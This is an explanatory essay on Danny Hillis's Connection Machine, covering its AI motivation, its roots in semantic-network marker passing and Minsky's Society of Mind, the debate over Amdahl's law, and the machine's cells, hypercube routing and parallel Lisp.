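# Danny Hillis's "The Connection Machine" and the AI aims of Thinking Machines

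## Why Hillis thought a thinking machine needed a million processors

The Connection Machine is a design for a computer made of very many small processors, each with a little memory. Software can link the processors in any pattern. Danny Hillis developed the design in the early 1980s as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied artificial intelligence under Marvin Minsky. Thinking Machines Corporation, which Hillis co-founded in 1983, later sold computers called Connection Machines.

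Two founding documents share the title *The Connection Machine*. In the first, an MIT memo, Hillis (1981) proposed a device for searching stored knowledge quickly and wrote that it was "not meant to be a general-purpose parallel computer". In the second, his doctoral dissertation, Hillis (1985) kept that purpose but added uses such as image processing and circuit simulation, along with a programming language and a prototype of 65,536 processors. He submitted the dissertation in May 1985, and MIT Press published the book version that year. MIT's catalogue dates the thesis 1988, so it can appear under either year.

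The dissertation opens with a prediction that people will someday, "perhaps soon", build a machine able to perform the functions of a human mind. Hillis thought many obstacles stood in the way, and he set out to remove one of them, the slowness of computers.

### Slow at what people find easy

Hillis's example is Picasso's *The Watering Place* (1905). A person can see at once that it shows a group of people and horses. A computer of 1985 would have had to start from hundreds of thousands of points and find the lines, the connected regions and the textures of the shadows. It would then have used these to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, and matched the shapes against a library of known forms to pick out faces and hands.

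A program that describes pictures also needs ordinary knowledge. A viewer sees a few wavy lines as hills only when expecting hills. Even with the right knowledge in memory, the program still has to find it. It can't rule out a fact before considering it, so it has to take up and reject facts that turn out not to matter, such as that people often sit on chairs or that horses can wear saddles. Then it must decide what is worth mentioning. "Two hills, partially obscured by lifeforms" would be accurate but useless. Hillis judged that researchers knew just enough to attempt such a program for simple pictures, and that the fastest computers of the day would need "many days" to run it. He offers no measurement to support that running time, so it is best read as an informed guess.

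The search for relevant knowledge worried Hillis most. Many AI programs of the period stored what they knew as a semantic network, a graph in which points stand for concepts and labelled links stand for relations between them. In the dissertation's small example, a link labelled "Color-of" joins Apple to Red, and a link labelled "Is-a" joins My-Apple to Apple. No link joins My-Apple to Red, so a program has to infer that my apple is red by following the two links in turn. A realistic network would have hundreds of thousands of concepts and millions of links, with further rules for exceptions, contradictions, causes, and parts and wholes. He wrote that a conventional computer could then take many hours to answer a question as simple as "Will my apple fall if I drop it?"

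This leads to the central complaint of the 1981 memo, that "programs become slow as they become smart", because each added fact gives them more to search through. Hillis reported that AI programs with a few hundred facts already took minutes over decisions they needed to make in seconds, and that with a few million facts they would take years. That estimate assumes that running time grows faster than the number of facts, as it can when a program has to try facts in combination. If time grew only in proportion, having about 10,000 times as many facts would turn ten minutes into ten weeks, which would still be far too slow.

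Hillis thought physics ruled out closing the gap with a faster processor of the ordinary kind. Even at the speed of light, a signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a six-inch cube from corner to corner, and a computer with a one-nanosecond cycle would be less than a hundred times faster than the machines of 1981. The six-inch size is the weak assumption, since processors later shrank to a single chip and ran several cycles per nanosecond. Even so, their shorter cycle times alone fall far short of a 10,000-fold speedup.

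### Idle silicon

A conventional computer has a memory, which holds the data, and a processor, which fetches items from memory, works on them and sends the results back. Hillis (1992), in *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?*, later compared this to a craftsman who walks to a store room for each piece of wood. When the work at the bench is slow, the walking adds little to the total time. If the bench work becomes a thousand times faster, the walking takes up nearly all the time. The computer scientist John Backus named this limit the von Neumann bottleneck, after John von Neumann, whose group laid out the two-part design in the 1940s.

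The design made sense when processors used fast, expensive vacuum tubes and memories used slower, cheaper parts such as delay lines, because it kept the few tubes as busy as possible. By 1985 both were made of silicon transistors, and Hillis argued that there was no longer a reason to separate them. A large computer contained about a square metre of silicon, worth roughly a million dollars. The processor took up two or three percent of it and was always busy, while the rest, nearly all memory, sat idle at any given moment.

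The 97 percent figure overstates the waste, because memory does its job by holding data even when nothing is reading it. Hillis expected memory to take up about half the hardware of a well-balanced Connection Machine too. His point about growth is harder to answer. Designers can easily add memory to a computer, but there was no obvious way to make a single processor bigger, so each larger machine has more data to move through the same narrow connection between memory and processor. A faster processor does not help, because the machine then spends its time moving data. Hillis proposed merging the processor and memory into a great many cells, each a tiny processor with its own small memory, so that the computing happens where the data already is.

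### Counting switches in the brain

Hillis supported this with a calculation. He estimated that the human brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at most 10³ times a second, which gives 10¹³ switching events a second. A large computer had perhaps 10⁹ transistors, each able to switch 10⁹ times a second, which gives 10¹⁸. By these figures the computer should be 100,000 times faster than the brain, though the dissertation mistakenly gives the factor as 10,000. "Yet we know the reality to be just the reverse", Hillis wrote, and he asked where the calculation had gone wrong.

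Hillis's answer was that computers are inefficient: the events that actually took place in a large computer were less than a tenth of one percent of the theoretical number. But a tenth of one percent of the theoretical 10¹⁸ is 10¹⁵, still a hundred times his figure for the brain. Inefficiency alone would explain why people outperform computers only if actual use were below a thousandth of one percent, which his figure allows but he does not claim. Idle memory doesn't account for so large a loss either. If all the silicon switched as busily as the two or three percent in the processor, the gain would be a factor of 33 to 50.

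So the argument needs something more. One possibility is that a neuron does more than a switch. If each firing counted as a thousand small operations, say one for each connection that passes it on, the brain's total would rise to 10¹⁶. That is still below the computer's theoretical 10¹⁸, but more than ten times the number of events that actually occurred in the computer. Hillis leaves this possibility out of the dissertation's calculation, which counts neurons and transistors as equals. The other possibility is that the brain uses better methods. Hillis writes that part of the problem is that "we do not yet fully understand the algorithms ...". If better methods are the explanation, a very fast machine with the wrong algorithms would still fail to describe the Picasso.

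Later events support Hillis's claim about speed better than his calculation does. In Thiel (2016), *Danny Hillis interview*, he said that methods for training neural networks (programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units) had been known for years but had worked only crudely on the Connection Machine. They succeeded at recognising faces and animals once people could run them thousands of times faster and on much more data. A lack of speed had been holding the field back, but Hillis had badly underestimated how much speed was needed. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, also recorded in 2016, he put his error at "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million".

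### One processor for each piece of the problem

A million processors are no use unless the work divides among them. Hillis had two reasons to expect that thinking would.

One of Hillis's reasons was the brain, which he called an existence proof. Neurons are about a million times slower than transistors, yet people recognise a face almost at once. By his figures, a neuron can switch no more than a thousand times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a thousand steps in sequence, and the rest of the work must happen in parallel. This is a strong argument that some highly parallel way of seeing and remembering exists, but it does much less to show which one. Hillis inferred from the speed of human answers that a computer could search a semantic network in parallel, which follows only if people answer by doing something like searching a semantic network.

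His other reason was a set of problems that come apart naturally when each piece of data has its own processor:

- **Pixels.** To smooth an image of a thousand by thousand points, a program replaces each point with the average of its four neighbours. With a processor at every point, each one passes its value right, left, up and down, and adds up what it receives. Four steps do the work of four million additions.
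- **Transistors.** To check the design of a chip, engineers simulate it. A chip with a hundred thousand transistors can occupy a hundred thousand processors, linked in the pattern of the circuit. Hillis thought it obvious that this could run in parallel, "since the transistors do it concurrently".
- **Concepts.** In a semantic network each concept gets a processor, with connections wherever the network has links. Inferences can then spread along many links at once, a technique that Hillis took from the AI researcher Scott Fahlman.

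Hillis based the figure of a million processors on the size of AI problems, not on the brain, which by his count has ten billion neurons. A thousand-by-thousand image has a million points. Large AI programs in Lisp, the field's usual programming language, used between a few hundred thousand and a million basic memory units, and the largest semantic networks, such as those for medical diagnosis, had a few hundred thousand links. Hillis also estimated that a machine with a few million processors would be about the size and price of an ordinary mainframe.

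### Amdahl's law

Most computer designers at the time thought this could not work. Amdahl (1967) argued against it in a conference paper written while he was at IBM. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed inherently sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that extra processors could never make a computer more than five to seven times faster. He added that real problems are irregular, which slows machines with a fixed geometric layout by a further factor of roughly three to ten.

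The general rule became known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *N* processors share the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 1 percent of a program is sequential, 65,536 processors run it about 100 times faster than one processor, and a million processors are still about 100 times faster. For 65,536 processors to reach half their maximum speed-up, the sequential share would have to be about 0.0015 percent.

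Hillis had a good response to the point about irregular problems, which was that software could rearrange the connections between his cells to fit the data. His response to the main point was weaker. He granted in the dissertation that parallel processing cannot speed up every computation, and that almost any application has portions that run best on a single processor, which is why an ordinary computer directs the Connection Machine. He recalled in 2016 that people kept dismissing the project by citing Amdahl's law, and that he "just bombed on ahead" without understanding what was wrong with it. He argued in Web of Stories' *Neurobiology and fast computing* that even if Amdahl was right about computing in general, the brain's slow neurons showed that the computations of intelligence had to be an exception.

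Hillis and Steele (1986) gave a proper reply to Amdahl in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, once there was a machine to program. They pointed out that a program's text stays the same length while its data can grow without limit. Dividing up the program gives a few parallel tasks, whereas dividing up the data gives as many as there are items. They also found that work that looks sequential often isn't. For example, running totals, such as a bank balance after each payment, can be computed in parallel, even though each total seems to depend on the one before. Each processor holds one number and adds to it the value one place to its left, then two places, then four, and so on. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 3, 4, 8, 10, which are the running totals. For 65,536 numbers this takes 16 rounds instead of 65,535 additions in a row. The processors do more additions altogether, but they do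 many of them at the same time. So some of the work Amdahl counted as sequential may have been sequential only because of how programs were written in 1967.

The best-known measurements came from another machine. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three physics and engineering programs at Sandia National Laboratories, run on 1,024 processors. Their sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of about 110 to 200. Gustafson's group got 1,016 to 1,021. The explanation is that people with a bigger computer do not run the same problem faster. They run a bigger problem in the same time, and the sequential part (loading the program, input and output) hardly grows. Gustafson therefore measured the sequential share *s′* on the parallel machine and used a different formula:

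scaled speed-up = *s′* + (1 − *s′*) × *N*

With *s′* at 1 percent and 65,536 processors, the result is about 64,900.

According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), newspapers took this to mean that a basic law of computing had been overturned. But the law still held. One percent of the running time on 65,536 processors is only about 15 parts in a hundred million of the time a single processor would need for the same enlarged problem. With that share as the serial fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 64,900. The dispute was about whether problems grow as processors are added.

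Gustafson's argument applies at least in part to Hillis's purpose. Hillis complained in the memo that answers took longer as a program learned more facts. He wanted to keep the time fixed as knowledge grew, with "processing power proportional to the size of the network". This is exactly the case Gustafson described seven years later. The Picasso example fits less well, because the picture stays the same size, the aim is to describe it sooner, and some stages have to wait for others.

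Snyder's *Type Architectures* describes a further limit, the Corollary of Modest Potential, on problems where the work grows faster than the data, which Snyder considers "the problems that matter". If doubling the data quadruples the work, 65,536 processors can handle only 256 times more data than one processor in the same time. If every added item doubles the work, they can handle only 16 more items. Finding the colour of an apple by following links is much less limited, because the work grows roughly with the number of links. But when reasoning has to try facts in combination, each added fact can double the work, and a million processors would then let Hillis's machine handle only about 20 more facts.

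## The theories of mind behind the design: semantic networks and Minsky's Society of Mind

Following links is the kind of reasoning that gains most from a million processors, and Hillis learned it from other people's work. He thanked Scott Fahlman, "whose thesis inspired the machine", in his dissertation's acknowledgements. He credited his mentor, Marvin Minsky, with more, writing that most of the ideas in the dissertation came directly or indirectly from discussions with him. Fahlman's influence is easy to see in the machine's instructions, while Minsky's is much harder to find.

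### Spreading markers

The method goes back to Ross Quillian, who proposed in 1968 that a program could search a semantic network by spreading markers through it. A marker is a single bit at each concept, either on or off. To find out what sort of thing an apple is, the program switches on the marker at Apple and has every marked concept pass the marker along its "Is-a" links. All the marked concepts do this at once, so the search takes only as many steps as there are links in the longest chain. The method attracted Hillis because the search time would be "essentially independent of the size of the network".

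In the late 1970s Fahlman worked out how to control the markers so that they performed useful deductions, and he proposed hardware for doing this. He described the system, NETL, in a book published in 1979. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) explains how it works. Each concept has its own small piece of hardware, which stores about 16 markers and can combine them with simple logic (for example, "switch on marker 3 if markers 1 and 2 are both on"). Each link is a private wire, and an outside computer sends the commands. Markers cannot cause congestion, because if a hundred copies of one marker reach a concept together, the concept just switches that marker on.

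Suppose a program needs to find every animal in its network, including lizards, which are linked to animals only through reptiles. An ordinary computer takes time proportional to the number of animals it finds, while a marker machine takes time proportional to the longest chain of links. With 100,000 kinds of animal in a hierarchy ten levels deep, the marker machine needs about ten steps and the ordinary computer about 100,000. This advantage depends on the hierarchy being broad and shallow. If the 100,000 kinds formed a single chain, each one a kind of the next, the markers would save no time.

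This came close to solving the problem Hillis described in his memo, that programs slow down as they learn more, and he first designed the Connection Machine to run programs of this sort. A year after the memo, *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics* (Hillis, 1982) still described the machine's purpose as handling semantic networks.

### Finding the red things

The memo includes a five-line program that finds every red thing in a network. The program has to deal with inheritance, since a crab-apple is red only because apples are, and with exceptions, since some apples are green. Take five objects, the first two of them Hillis's own:

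- **Apple** has a colour link to Red.
- **Crab-apple** is a kind of apple and has no colour link.
- **Granny Smith** is a kind of apple and has a colour link to Green.
- **Lunch apple** is a Granny Smith and has no colour link.
- **Banana** has a colour link to Yellow.

Hillis described the markers as sets. Set A consists of all the nodes whose marker A is on, and one instruction acts on every member of a set at once.

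| Step | What the machine does | Objects in the set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows colour links backwards from Red and puts what it finds in A | A: apple |
| 2 | Puts every node except Red in B | B: all five |
| 3 | Follows colour links backwards from everything in B, and makes the result the new B | B: Granny Smith, banana |
| 4 | Swaps B for everything outside B | B: apple, crab-apple, lunch apple |
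| 5 | Starts from A and follows "kind of" links backwards as far as they go, entering only members of B, and puts the result in C | C: apple, crab-apple |

After step 4, B holds everything that might be red, because it has no link to any other colour. In step 5 the marker spreads from apple to crab-apple. It cannot enter Granny Smith, so it never reaches the lunch apple behind it, and that is the right answer. (Hillis's comment on the last line is that C gets all the red things, so the apple has to count as reached from itself. His other example of the same instruction finds John's ancestors and presumably leaves John out. Read that way, the program needs a sixth line to add A to C.)

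Adding a true fact can make the program give a wrong answer. Suppose someone adds a link recording that the lunch apple is a kind of apple. Step 5 now reaches the lunch apple directly from apple, without passing through Granny Smith, and the program wrongly reports that the lunch apple is red. Hillis does not give this example, but he wrote that many marker strategies were "just heuristic" and gave wrong answers in complicated cases. Nobody had managed to express the more carefully defined knowledge languages of the time, such as OWL and OMEGA, in markers.

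### The man who is his own father

Some questions are hard to answer with markers even when the network is simple. Hillis's example is finding every man in a family tree who is recorded as his own father, which would be a mistake in the records. If a program marks all the men and passes the marker along the links to their fathers, every man with a recorded son receives it, but nothing shows which son it came from. The program can test one man by marking him alone and seeing whether the marker comes back to him. To test everyone at once, it needs a separate marker for each man. With 16 markers it can test at most 16 men at a time, so 100,000 men would take at least 6,250 passes.

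The same difficulty comes up with ordinary questions, such as which people live in the town where they were born. A marker can show that someone was born in some town and lives in some town, but not that the two are the same town, unless each town has its own marker.

Hillis solved this by letting cells send each other addresses as well as markers. An address identifies a particular cell, so each man's cell can fetch its father's address and compare it with its own, and all the men's cells can do this at once. Hillis doesn't write this program out, but it needs only a handful of the memo's instructions. Addresses let the machine perform what databases call a join, which matches records through a value they share. A machine that passes only markers can pick out records or fields but cannot join them in parallel. William Woods, who also worked on semantic networks, had already tried attaching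 subscripts to markers, which Hillis described in his bibliography as "half way to pointers".

Fahlman and colleagues classed Hillis's design as a message-passing system, the most powerful type of parallel design they considered and "by far the most complex". Two copies of a marker can merge into one, but two different addresses cannot, so messages can pile up and the machine needs hardware to route them. Addressing also let the Connection Machine do much more than search semantic networks. Hillis noted in the dissertation that handling addresses and building new structures mattered mainly for applications other than marker passing. Because addressing gave the machine uses beyond Fahlman's theory of knowledge, the machine depended less on that theory being right.

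### A mind made of mindless parts

Minsky began developing his Society of Mind theory in the early 1970s, and his book of that name came out after Hillis had finished his dissertation. Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, summarised the theory for the US Office of Naval Research, which had funded the work. The theory describes a mind as a very large collection of agents, each doing something too simple to count as thinking. Agents form specialised agencies. One agency might recognise a cup while another moves the hand towards it.

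No central thinker understands what all these agencies are doing. They represent things in different ways, so they cannot understand one another either. Minsky thought they exploited each other more than they cooperated. An agency learns that setting off another has a useful effect, but not how the other produces it. Some agencies act as managers and settle conflicts over shared resources. A manager sees only summaries from its subordinates, because the full detail would overwhelm it.

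In a 1979 paper, Minsky proposed a theory of memory based on these agents. When a person solves a problem, the mind creates a "K-line", a unit that connects to the agents active at the time. Switching on the K-line later reactivates those agents. A person who remembers how they mended a tap therefore partly returns to the state of mind they were in when they mended it.

In his bibliography Hillis described K-lines as a theory of memory "that would work well on the Connection Machine". They suit it because a K-line is a node with many links, and activating all its agents at once is a form of marker passing. The bibliography also uses the phrase "society of mind", listing Minsky's 1980 paper on jokes and the unconscious as one of the early papers on the theory. The society of mind plays no part in the dissertation's opening chapter, where Hillis relies on Fahlman's networks to make the case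 for the machine. K-lines appear only in that chapter's notes, in a list of schemes that other researchers had designed with parallel computing in mind.

That makes it hard to read the acknowledgement to Minsky as an account of where the design came from. Hillis was generous with his thanks, and he also credited "many of the key early ideas" to discussions with Gerald Sussman, his thesis supervisor. Minsky had taught Hillis and, with his family, more or less adopted him when he moved to Boston. Hillis seems to have taken from him a general way of thinking about minds more than a specification for a computer.

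### Does the theory fit the machine?

In the 1988 report, Minsky called his theory "ideally adapted to parallel processing" and wrote that several students were adapting it to the Connection Machine. He added that it was no accident that the machine could support the theory, since the two had "developed in the same environment".

The two schemes do share one important idea, that a processor's connections matter more than what it can do. Minsky held that most of what a mind knows lies in the connections between its processes, and Hillis wrote in the memo that the connections between cells "represent the contents of the memory".

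The details match less well. A cell is too small to be an agent. Hillis wrote that a single cell was "incapable of performing meaningful computation on its own", and even one concept in a semantic network may need a tree of cells. A program could build each agent out of many cells, so this is not a serious problem, but Minsky's theory gives no reason to make the cells so small.

It is harder to explain how identical cells, all running the same program, could behave like a society of specialists. Minsky replied that the agents all use similar processes and differ mainly in their connections, so having to run nearly identical programs doesn't restrict them much. His argument has some merit, since identical transistors make very different circuits when they are wired differently. But his agencies also use different kinds of representation, and they will eventually need to do different things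 at the same time. On a machine with one shared stream of instructions, they have to take turns. If thirty kinds of agents each need a different instruction, most of the cells will be waiting most of the time. Hillis had originally imagined a machine whose cells ran separate programs, which would have suited Minsky's theory better.

Minsky's theory also called for less wiring than Hillis's machine had. Minsky expected agencies to communicate little with one another. He therefore conjectured that a system for commonsense reasoning could grow without needing more connections per processor, and that engineers could join small machines into large ones with relatively few extra wires. Hillis let any cell communicate with any other, and reported that the network for this accounted for most of the machine's cost, wiring and power consumption. If Minsky was right, a mature mind would leave much of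 that capacity unused. The best defence of Hillis's choice is that nobody knew where the boundaries between agencies would fall. Flexible connections let programmers try different boundaries, and perhaps let the program find them itself.

The dissertation does not explain how agents would come to work together. An ordinary computer directs the cells from outside, much as in NETL. This does not rule out running a society of agents on the machine, because centrally controlled hardware can run a program that has no central thinker. But the programmer has to supply everything Minsky was trying to explain, including the managers, the summaries and the settling of conflicts.

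Hillis was drawn to the idea that complicated behaviour could arise from simple parts. In a later piece for the website Edge, he said that he liked making things with complicated behaviours, and that the ultimate example was a mind. In the dissertation's last chapter, he suggests that very large computers will come to obey simple overall laws, much as physical systems do, because many small interactions add up to something regular. He called this line of thought "more profound, and therefore more likely to be wrong". Even if it is right, it offers little help with intelligence, because a mind would have to keep and organise the information about its parts. By Hillis's own account, simple laws appear because adding up the parts loses that information, leaving only properties such as total momentum.

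### Not a model of the brain

Hillis used the brain's speed as evidence that parallel thinking was possible, but he did not try to copy its structure. He once considered becoming a neurophysiologist and thanked a friend for talking him out of it. In his bibliography, he described a book on the organisation of the cerebral cortex as "reverse engineering of the competition".

Fahlman and colleagues did not find message passing plausible "as a detailed model of processing in the brain". They do not argue the point at length, but a neuron has no known way to read an address and forward a message to it. They also noted that NETL stores each concept in a particular place, so if a piece of hardware fails, the knowledge in it is lost. Many researchers thought the brain was more likely to spread each concept over many units. Hillis's scheme for semantic networks gives each concept its own processor,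 so it also stores each concept in a particular place, as NETL does.

Hillis's bibliography lists a 1983 article by the psychologist John Anderson with evidence that people take longer to recall information when a concept has more links. The Connection Machine would also take somewhat longer to search a concept with more links, because a message has to pass through a larger tree of cells. The design and the finding agree at least in direction, but Hillis does not make the comparison himself, and many other designs would slow down in the same way.

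Fahlman and colleagues' more damaging criticism was that marker passing itself was very poor at imperfect matches, where some features are faint or missing, and unsuitable for recognising a whole and its parts together. The Picasso picture that opens Hillis's dissertation presents exactly this difficulty. Marker passing had inspired the machine and could help to find facts about horses, but it could do little to recognise a horse in a picture.

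For recognition, Fahlman and colleagues favoured networks that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They built on John Hopfield's 1982 network of two-state units joined by links of different strengths. The strengths define an energy, which measures how badly the current pattern fits what the network has stored. Each unit repeatedly switches to whichever state gives the lower energy, and the network settles into a stored pattern that resembles the one it started from. The Boltzmann machine, which Fahlman and colleagues introduced as a new design, adds randomness so that the network can escape a poor fit and find a better one. They thought it looked very promising for recognition, but only "on paper" until someone had run large simulations.

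Hillis called Hopfield's model the first interesting progress in neural networks for many years and wrote that it "fits very well with the Connection Machine". He said much the same of the "connectionist" theories of Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, which also built intelligence out of networks of simple units. The fit with Hopfield's model is imperfect, because the guarantee that the energy never rises depends on units switching one at a time, each with up-to-date information about the others. If all the cells switch together, two units that suppress each other can both turn on, then both turn off, and keep alternating. A programmer can avoid this by updating only some of the units at each step, but this gives up some of the parallelism.

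Minsky was more doubtful about connectionism than Hillis, his former student. In 1988 he accepted that such networks could learn to recognise many kinds of pattern, and he wanted to combine them with symbolic methods such as semantic networks. But he expected that a single, highly connected network would struggle to learn several different kinds of task, and that the tasks would interfere with each other more as the network grew, though he wrote that only the future would tell. This expectation has proved wrong. Single neural networks now translate, write programs and prove theorems, and they have generally improved at all of these as they have grown.

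## How the machine computes: cells, connections and a parallel Lisp

In the dissertation, Hillis derived the machine's design from one small problem, finding the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph, rather than from a theory of mind. He chose it because it is simple and useful, and because it resembles marker passing, except that numbers spread along the links instead of single bits.

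### Labelling a graph

The method has four steps:

1. Label every point with infinity.
2. Change the label of the starting point, A, to 0.
3. Give each of the other points a new label, one higher than the lowest label among its neighbours. Repeat this until the target, B, has a finite label.
4. Read off B's label, which is the length of the shortest path.

An example graph has six points and the links A–C, A–D, C–D, C–F, D–E and E–B. In each round, all the points update their labels at the same time, using their neighbours' labels from the round before.

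| Point | Neighbours | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A, D, F | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | A, C, E | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | D, B | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 2 |
| F | C | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 2 |
| B | E | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 3 |

B gets the label 3 in the third round, and the program stops. Starting at B and repeatedly moving to a neighbour with a lower label recovers the path, which leads through E and D to A. The program also labels F, a dead end, but this takes no extra time when every point has its own processor.

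Hillis's example has 10,000 points, with an average of about 100 random links each. Almost any two points are within three links of each other, so the third step runs two or three times and the method takes about six steps. A direct translation into ordinary Lisp goes through every link of every point in every round, for a total of about three million operations. Hillis reported that finding a path in a test graph took about an hour on a VAX-11/750, a common mid-sized computer of the time.

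This comparison is unfair to the VAX. Hillis conceded that a good programmer would pass on labels only from points that had just changed, and he noted that programs commonly spread labels from A and B at the same time until the labels met. B has about 100 neighbours, or 1 percent of all the points, so a program using the second method could mark those neighbours and then work outwards from A. It should reach a marked point after looking at a few hundred links, which is about a ten-thousandth of the work. At the same speed per link, that would cut the hour to less than a second.

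Hillis objected that each of these tricks helps with some graphs and hurts with others, and that they make programs harder to understand. He preferred to keep the simple method and build a machine to match it. This is a sensible way to design a machine, but the hour on the VAX is poor evidence of how much faster the new one would be.

### Two requirements

The third step changes every point at once, so every point needs a processor. Hillis therefore first required that the machine have enough processors to allocate as needed, in proportion to the size of the problem. Any real machine has a finite number of processors, but programmers already accept a similar limit on memory, which is usually large enough that they can forget about it. Hillis argued that mass production could make so many processors affordable, but only if each was very simple and had very little memory.

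His second requirement was that software make the connections. Every graph has a different pattern of links, and nobody can rewire a computer for each one, so any cell must be able to communicate with any other, and the program must be able to change which cells are connected. Hillis again compared the machine to memory, where a program can move data from location 4 to location 1000 as easily as to location 5, even though location 5 may be right beside location 4 and location 1000 on the far side of the machine.

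Virtual connections meet this requirement. One cell connects to another by storing that cell's address, and the routers carry messages between them as if a wire joined them. In a 1984 paper, Hillis wrote that the essential idea of the machine is that a regular array with only local wiring can behave as if it had any pattern of wiring. This also lets engineers rearrange the physical wires without rewriting the software.

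### Trees of cells

A point in a graph can have any number of links, but a small cell has room for only a few addresses. Hillis's solution was to represent each point by a tree of cells, each with three connections, one to the cell above and two to whatever lies below. A point with four links needs three cells: one at the top and two beneath it, which have two links each. In general, a point with *d* links needs *d* − 1 cells. Every link has two ends, so a graph with *V* points and *E* links needs

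cells = 2*E* − *V*

The formula gives no cells for a point with a single link, though in practice such a point needs one. If 10,000 points have 100 links each, there are 500,000 links, and the graph needs 990,000 cells. Elsewhere the dissertation gives this graph a million links, apparently counting each one from both ends, which would raise the formula's result to 1,990,000. Even the lower figure nearly fills a machine with a million cells. It is about 15 times the prototype's 65,536 cells, so the graph would fit there only if each cell did the work of several in turn.

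A semantic network with the same number of links would need about twice as many cells, because its links have labels. In *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)*, Hillis (1981) gave each link its own cell, connected to the two concepts and to the type of link. The fact that apples are red takes one link cell, connected to the trees for Apple, Red and Color-of. With 500,000 links, this design adds 500,000 cells for the links and nearly as many again for the trees that represent the types.

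The trees also do some of the computing. To find the lowest of 100 labels, each cell compares the two values that reach it from below and passes the lower one up. The answer reaches the top after seven levels of comparison, while a single processor would have to make 99 comparisons in a row. A tree can also add up numbers, count items or spread a value from the top to every link.

The figure of six steps does not include the time this takes. For a point with 100 links, a label has to travel down six connections, cross to a neighbouring tree and climb six more. Each round takes at least 13 messages in sequence, so three rounds take about 40. That is still very few, and the number grows slowly, because doubling a point's links adds only one level to its tree.

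This holds only if the trees stay balanced. A lopsided tree could become a chain of 99 cells, and a label would have to pass through them one at a time. Carl Feynman found a way to prevent this with one extra bit per cell. Each new link enters at the top of the tree and turns left or right at each cell according to that cell's bit. It flips the bit as it passes, so the next link goes the other way.

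Programs also need to attach new cells to thousands of trees at once, without giving two trees the same free cell. One method in the dissertation numbers the places that need a cell from 0 up, and numbers the free cells the same way. The 57th place and the 57th free cell, for example, both send their addresses to a prearranged third cell, which connects them.

### Crossing the hypercube

The virtual connections run over physical wires. In the prototype, each router serves 16 cells, and the 4,096 routers form a hypercube. Each router has a 12-bit address, and a wire joins two routers if their addresses differ in exactly one bit. With three-bit addresses, there would be eight routers, arranged like the corners of a cube. With 12 bits, each router has 12 wires, and a message needs to cross at most 12 wires. On a square grid of 4,096 routers, it could need to cross as many as 126.

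A message carries a relative address, which has a 1 for every bit where its current router's address differs from its destination's. Each time the message crosses a wire, one of these 1s changes to a 0, and when only 0s are left it has arrived. All the routers cycle through the 12 dimensions in the same order, starting with the rightmost bit.

For example, a message at router 5 might have the relative address 000001000100, in which bits 2 and 6 are 1s, counting from the right and starting at 0. The message stays where it is while the routers deal with dimensions 0 and 1. At dimension 2 it crosses to router 1, and its address becomes 000001000000. At dimension 6 it crosses to router 65, and its address becomes all 0s. At the end of the cycle, router 65 uses other bits in the message to deliver it to the right one of its 16 cells.

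Only one message can use a wire at a time, and the one that has waited longest at the router goes first. If the wire for dimension 2 is busy, our message can still cross at dimension 6, which takes it to router 69. It then has to wait until the next cycle to cross at dimension 2, which it does from router 69 over a different wire.

Each router can hold seven waiting messages. When it is in danger of running out of space, it sends its most recent arrival over any free wire, even in the wrong direction. A move in the wrong direction turns a 0 in the relative address into a 1, so the message has one more wire to cross. Hillis could prove that, without these detours, *k* messages would all arrive within 12*k* cycles, because they start with at most 12*k* wires to cross in total and at least one message makes progress in each cycle. The proof fails with the detours, and he left the question as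 an "unsolved problem". His simulations suggested that the occasional backward step did little harm.

Heavy traffic slows the network even when everything works. A message to a random destination crosses six wires on average, so a router with 12 wires can take in at most two new messages per cycle. If all 16 of its cells send a message at once, the router needs at least eight cycles to take them in. Hillis found that about half the wires usually went unused, which would raise that to about 16 cycles.

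Hillis had rejected the hypercube in 1981. He was planning for a million cells, and in the memo he called it "unwireable" for numbers that large. He wrote in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics* that such a machine "would have been all wires". A million-node hypercube has 20 wires at each node and more than ten million altogether. Many of them have to be long, because a node's 20 neighbours cannot all sit beside it on a flat circuit board.

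The memo's alternative was a folded torus. A torus is a grid with its opposite edges joined. Hillis added a wire from each node to the one farthest away, then twisted and folded the layout so that these pairs lay side by side. Each fold halves the longest path between nodes and doubles the density of the wiring, and enough folds produce a hypercube with some extra wires. A designer can keep folding until the connectors can hold no more wires, which Hillis calculated would happen after two folds with the parts available in 1981.

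Wiring the prototype was a much smaller problem, because it had only 24,576 wires between its routers. The wires for five of the 12 dimensions stayed on a single circuit board, and those for four more connected boards in the same group, so only a quarter of the wires ran between groups. Hillis does not say directly why he changed his mind, but he wrote that the best pattern would vary from year to year with the cost of boards and connectors. The prototype did not disprove the memo, because it did not require wiring a million nodes.

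### A Lisp for the whole machine

Programmers using CmLisp did not have to think about any of this. Hillis developed many of its features with Guy Steele, who wrote the first implementation. CmLisp extends Common Lisp and puts the operation first, so `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2. A program runs one step at a time, but a single step can act on a huge amount of data.

The data is stored in xectors (pronounced "zek-tors"), which are sets of index-value pairs such as `{SKY→BLUE GRASS→GREEN APPLE→RED}`. Each pair has its own cell, with the index acting as the cell's name and the value held in its memory. If the indices are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the programmer can leave them out and write `[BLUE GREEN RED]`. Steele and Hillis's *Connection Machine Lisp* later renamed the general structure a "xapping" and kept "xector" for this numbered kind.

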